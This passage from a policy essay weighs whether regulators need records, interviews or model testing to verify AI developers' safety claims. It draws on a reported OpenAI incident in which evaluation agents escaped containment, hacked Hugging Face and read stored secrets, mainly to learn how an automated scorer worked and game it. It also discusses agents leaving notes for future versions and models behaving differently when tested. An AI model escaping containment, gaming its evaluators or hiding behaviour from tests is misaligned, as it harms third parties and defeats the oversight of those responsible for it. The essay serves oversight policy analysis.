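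Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology raises a different objection, which concerns OpenAI's plan for mandatory CAISI tests that could not stop a release. Khan argues that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" rather than a real gate. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) Khan accepts that publicity and later liability are workable for most risks, but they are weakest against a catastrophe because neither can undo one.

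### The Midas Project complaint

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

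OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had not shown such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

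Outsiders could establish quite a lot from the published documents, including the text of the framework, the model's risk level, and OpenAI's reliance on a clarification issued with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

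They could not find out when OpenAI had adopted its reading of the framework. If the advisory group applied the autonomy condition in its January minutes, OpenAI had a defensible policy but worded it badly. If the condition first appeared in a draft written days before release, it looks more like an excuse. A subpoena for the minutes and drafts could probably settle this, but testing the model would not help.

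Testing would probably have narrowed, but not ended, the other half of the dispute, which was whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure that and relied on proxy tests. Officials could have given the model longer and harder tasks, but they would also have had to decide how much autonomy was too much.

A representative of California's attorney general told Fortune that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but the representative would not confirm or deny an investigation. A week later, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office announced an investigative subpoena in September, seven months after the complaint and after the Hugging Face hack. Fortune (2026) had reported in July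 that experts were again questioning the same kind of safeguard, this time for OpenAI's large-scale internal use of its models.

### How the Hugging Face incident became known

Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The most intense part of the attack had ended on July 13. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that an internal monitoring tool raised an alert at OpenAI on July 19, that the company found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and that it said so publicly on July 21.

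Accounts differ slightly on the date of the discovery. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, staff found the evidence over the weekend of July 18 and 19. The company's internal tickets would show which date is right.

In May an internal OpenAI team had already noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents went on to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets,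 including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

The public learned about these warnings only on August 26, when OpenAI published its technical report. Before then, some of the news came from other companies. On July 28 an executive at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agents had also hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

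State officials were working largely from press reports. In a letter released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI on August 3 to preserve 11 categories of records, including records of any earlier break-ins, notes that agents had left for future versions of themselves, and staff complaints about safeguards. Several items quoted news stories or OpenAI's own announcement. The officials might not have known to ask for the notes if someone had not told Reuters about them. Members of Congress also demanded key records, "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

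OpenAI first said that the agents went to Hugging Face for the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, who received about 1,300 agent transcripts, concluded that the agents could already produce answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. This is good evidence for the records position, because outsiders corrected the developer's sincere account of its own incident by reading transcripts.

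### Whether any power would have revealed it earlier

An inspector stationed at OpenAI would have had the best chance. The main part of the attack began on July 8, eleven days after the June 27 alert, and an inspector who read the alert queue every morning could have asked why the test was still running. But OpenAI's staff had looked at that alert and let the test continue, and an inspector who knew less about the system might have agreed with them. The inspectors at Davis-Besse similarly saw rust without understanding what it meant.

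A written rule would make that mistake less likely. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). If the law required developers to keep test agents off the internet, an inspector could treat any unauthorized connection as a violation without first judging how serious it was.

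A document demand would probably have been too slow. If officials had made a routine request on July 1 for the previous quarter's alerts and allowed 20 days for a reply, the records would have arrived on July 21, the day OpenAI went public. A demand in early June might have revealed the May events, but officials had no particular reason to send one. They had no particular reason to conduct interviews either, although a member of the team that saw the agents in May could have contacted the office unprompted.

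A broader reporting duty might have done more than any power to investigate. The July bill counts even a harmless loss of control as an incident. Under it, OpenAI might have had to tell the government about the May events weeks before the attack, unless it decided that an agent briefly getting onto the internet was not a loss of control. Officials could have checked that decision against the alert records.

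Testing the models would have been a poor way to find this incident. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a right to test models before public release would not have covered it. Officials with earlier access might have noticed the tendency behind the attack. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible, and officials who created those conditions could have seen the model break rules to finish. But testing would not have shown them that other agents had already reached the internet in May, and the test itself might also have led to an escape.

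OpenAI's training records also showed that, in some runs, agents had received rewards after using unintended methods to get around missing or broken tools. Such rewards can reinforce the habit. A test could reveal the habit, but officials would need the training records to find out where it came from and whether later models were likely to have it.

### Which of the five claims records can settle

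The two cases suggest how far records and interviews would go with the invented developer:

| Claim | What records and interviews can establish | What running the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computing power below the threshold | Whether it is true, if the cloud provider's records agree with the developer's | Almost nothing |
| 2. Below the danger line on a biological-weapons test | Whether the developer reported its score accurately and left out a higher one | A score from a different or harder test |
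| 3. Safeguards let through 2% | Whether 2% of the developer's own requests got through | The rate on fresh requests |
| 4. Followed its framework, with a review before internal use | Whether it is true, in most cases | Nothing, unless the framework's rules depend on what the model can do |
| 5. No critical safety incident | That it is false, if they contain an incident; otherwise only that it is likely | Nothing |

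The paperwork objection is too strong for claims 1, 4 and 5. An office could check facts about the world without running the model, by comparing a developer's training logs with a cloud provider's invoices, or a review date with what the person who signed the review remembers. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows the main exception. On OpenAI's reading, its safeguards depended on the model's autonomy, so officials could not fully judge whether it had followed the framework without judging the model.

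The objection is right about claims 2 and 3. Records would expose a developer that invented a score or hid a worse one, but they could not show how the model would perform under other conditions. Claims 2 and 3 are also the most informative about whether the model is dangerous.

Officials could partly check claim 3 through an ordinary customer account, without special authority, but the developer could suspend the account if they tried to get around its filters. A statute should forbid such suspensions even if Congress is unwilling to grant deeper access.

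### An honest report of a badly designed test

Suppose the biological-weapons test consists of 100 multiple-choice questions about published research. The model scores 38, below the danger line of 50. Claim 2 is true, the logs are genuine, nobody left out a higher score, and every employee interviewed believes the test is good.

The 100-question test measures the model's recall of facts. A dangerous user may need other help, such as several weeks of troubleshooting experiments that keep failing. Suppose officials simulated that work with harmless materials and found that novices completed 60% of the tasks with the model and 20% without it. The developer's files could not contain this result because nobody at the company had run such a test. A biologist who read the 100 questions might suspect that they tested the wrong thing, but would have to run the model to find out how much that mattered.

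If engineers had privately called the test useless, the published score might be legally misleading, and a subpoena could turn up their messages, but there would be nothing incriminating to find if everyone had believed in the test. OpenAI's proxy tests for autonomy pose a milder version of this problem. The company openly said it lacked a definitive measure, but even its complete records could not show what a better measure would have found.

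A supporter of relying on records could reply that the administrator has done its job once it confirms that a statement about a test is true, even if the test is bad. That is a fair reading of SB 53 but a weak argument for preemption. The states would be giving up their own rules in exchange for information about danger, and an accurately reported score from a bad test could provide little of it.

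Officials need testing authority to verify claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but they mostly do not need it to verify other disclosures. A private verifier could run some of the tests. But if officials doubted the design of those tests, they still could not verify the claims unless they could run a better test themselves or order one.

### What a power to block release adds

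Khan's objection is strongest when a disclosure is true. Suppose the invented developer honestly reports that its model scored 70, well over the danger line, and releases the model anyway. Officials repeat the test and also get 70. They have verified the disclosure, but the public is no safer unless someone has the power to act on the result.

Even if officials cannot block anything, a test that shows a disclosure is false can support a penalty for the false statement and trigger promises in the developer's own framework. If officials had shown in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, OpenAI would have had to add the promised safeguards or risk breaking SB 53, even on its own reading of the framework. But the law also lets a developer rewrite its framework, "changing it as needed", as the Midas Project's Tyler Johnston put it, which limits that pressure.

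A power limited to public releases also would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, since the main model involved was not for sale. The fifteen attorneys general could only ask OpenAI to stop running that kind of evaluation. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act's government tests as coming before both internal and external deployment. Those tests would cover a model like OpenAI's only if "internal deployment" included research and evaluation, and a developer might argue that a model still under test had not been deployed.

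### What tests of a model miss

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can seldom show that the model lacks one, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or stopped too soon. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, for example, states that the company treated its coding model as high-risk for cybersecurity without "definitive evidence" that it reached that threshold. For claim 2, one well-documented score above the danger line would be strong evidence of danger, while a low score from officials would only make the developer's result more believable.

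Models can also recognize a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. The agents at OpenAI knew that an automated scorer would judge them, and METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents put nearly all their effort into convincing the scorer that their answers were legitimate.

This could make both test-based claims look better than they should. A model that held back on weapons questions would get a lower score on claim 2, and one that refused more often during tests would lower the failure rate in claim 3. Officials who repeated the developer's test would probably get the same misleadingly good result, because the model could detect their test too. Close agreement between the two results would then be much weaker evidence than it appeared. Officials can reduce the problem by making some tests look like ordinary work and comparing the results with records of how the model behaves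 with real users.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on only during those tests. University researchers exposed the difference in emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

Testing could not help verify claim 5, even if the model behaved naturally in every test. If officials had been free to run OpenAI's research model for all of June, they might have learned a good deal about its capabilities. But they would have had to read the company's logs or talk to the team that saw it happen to find out that agents had already reached the internet in May.
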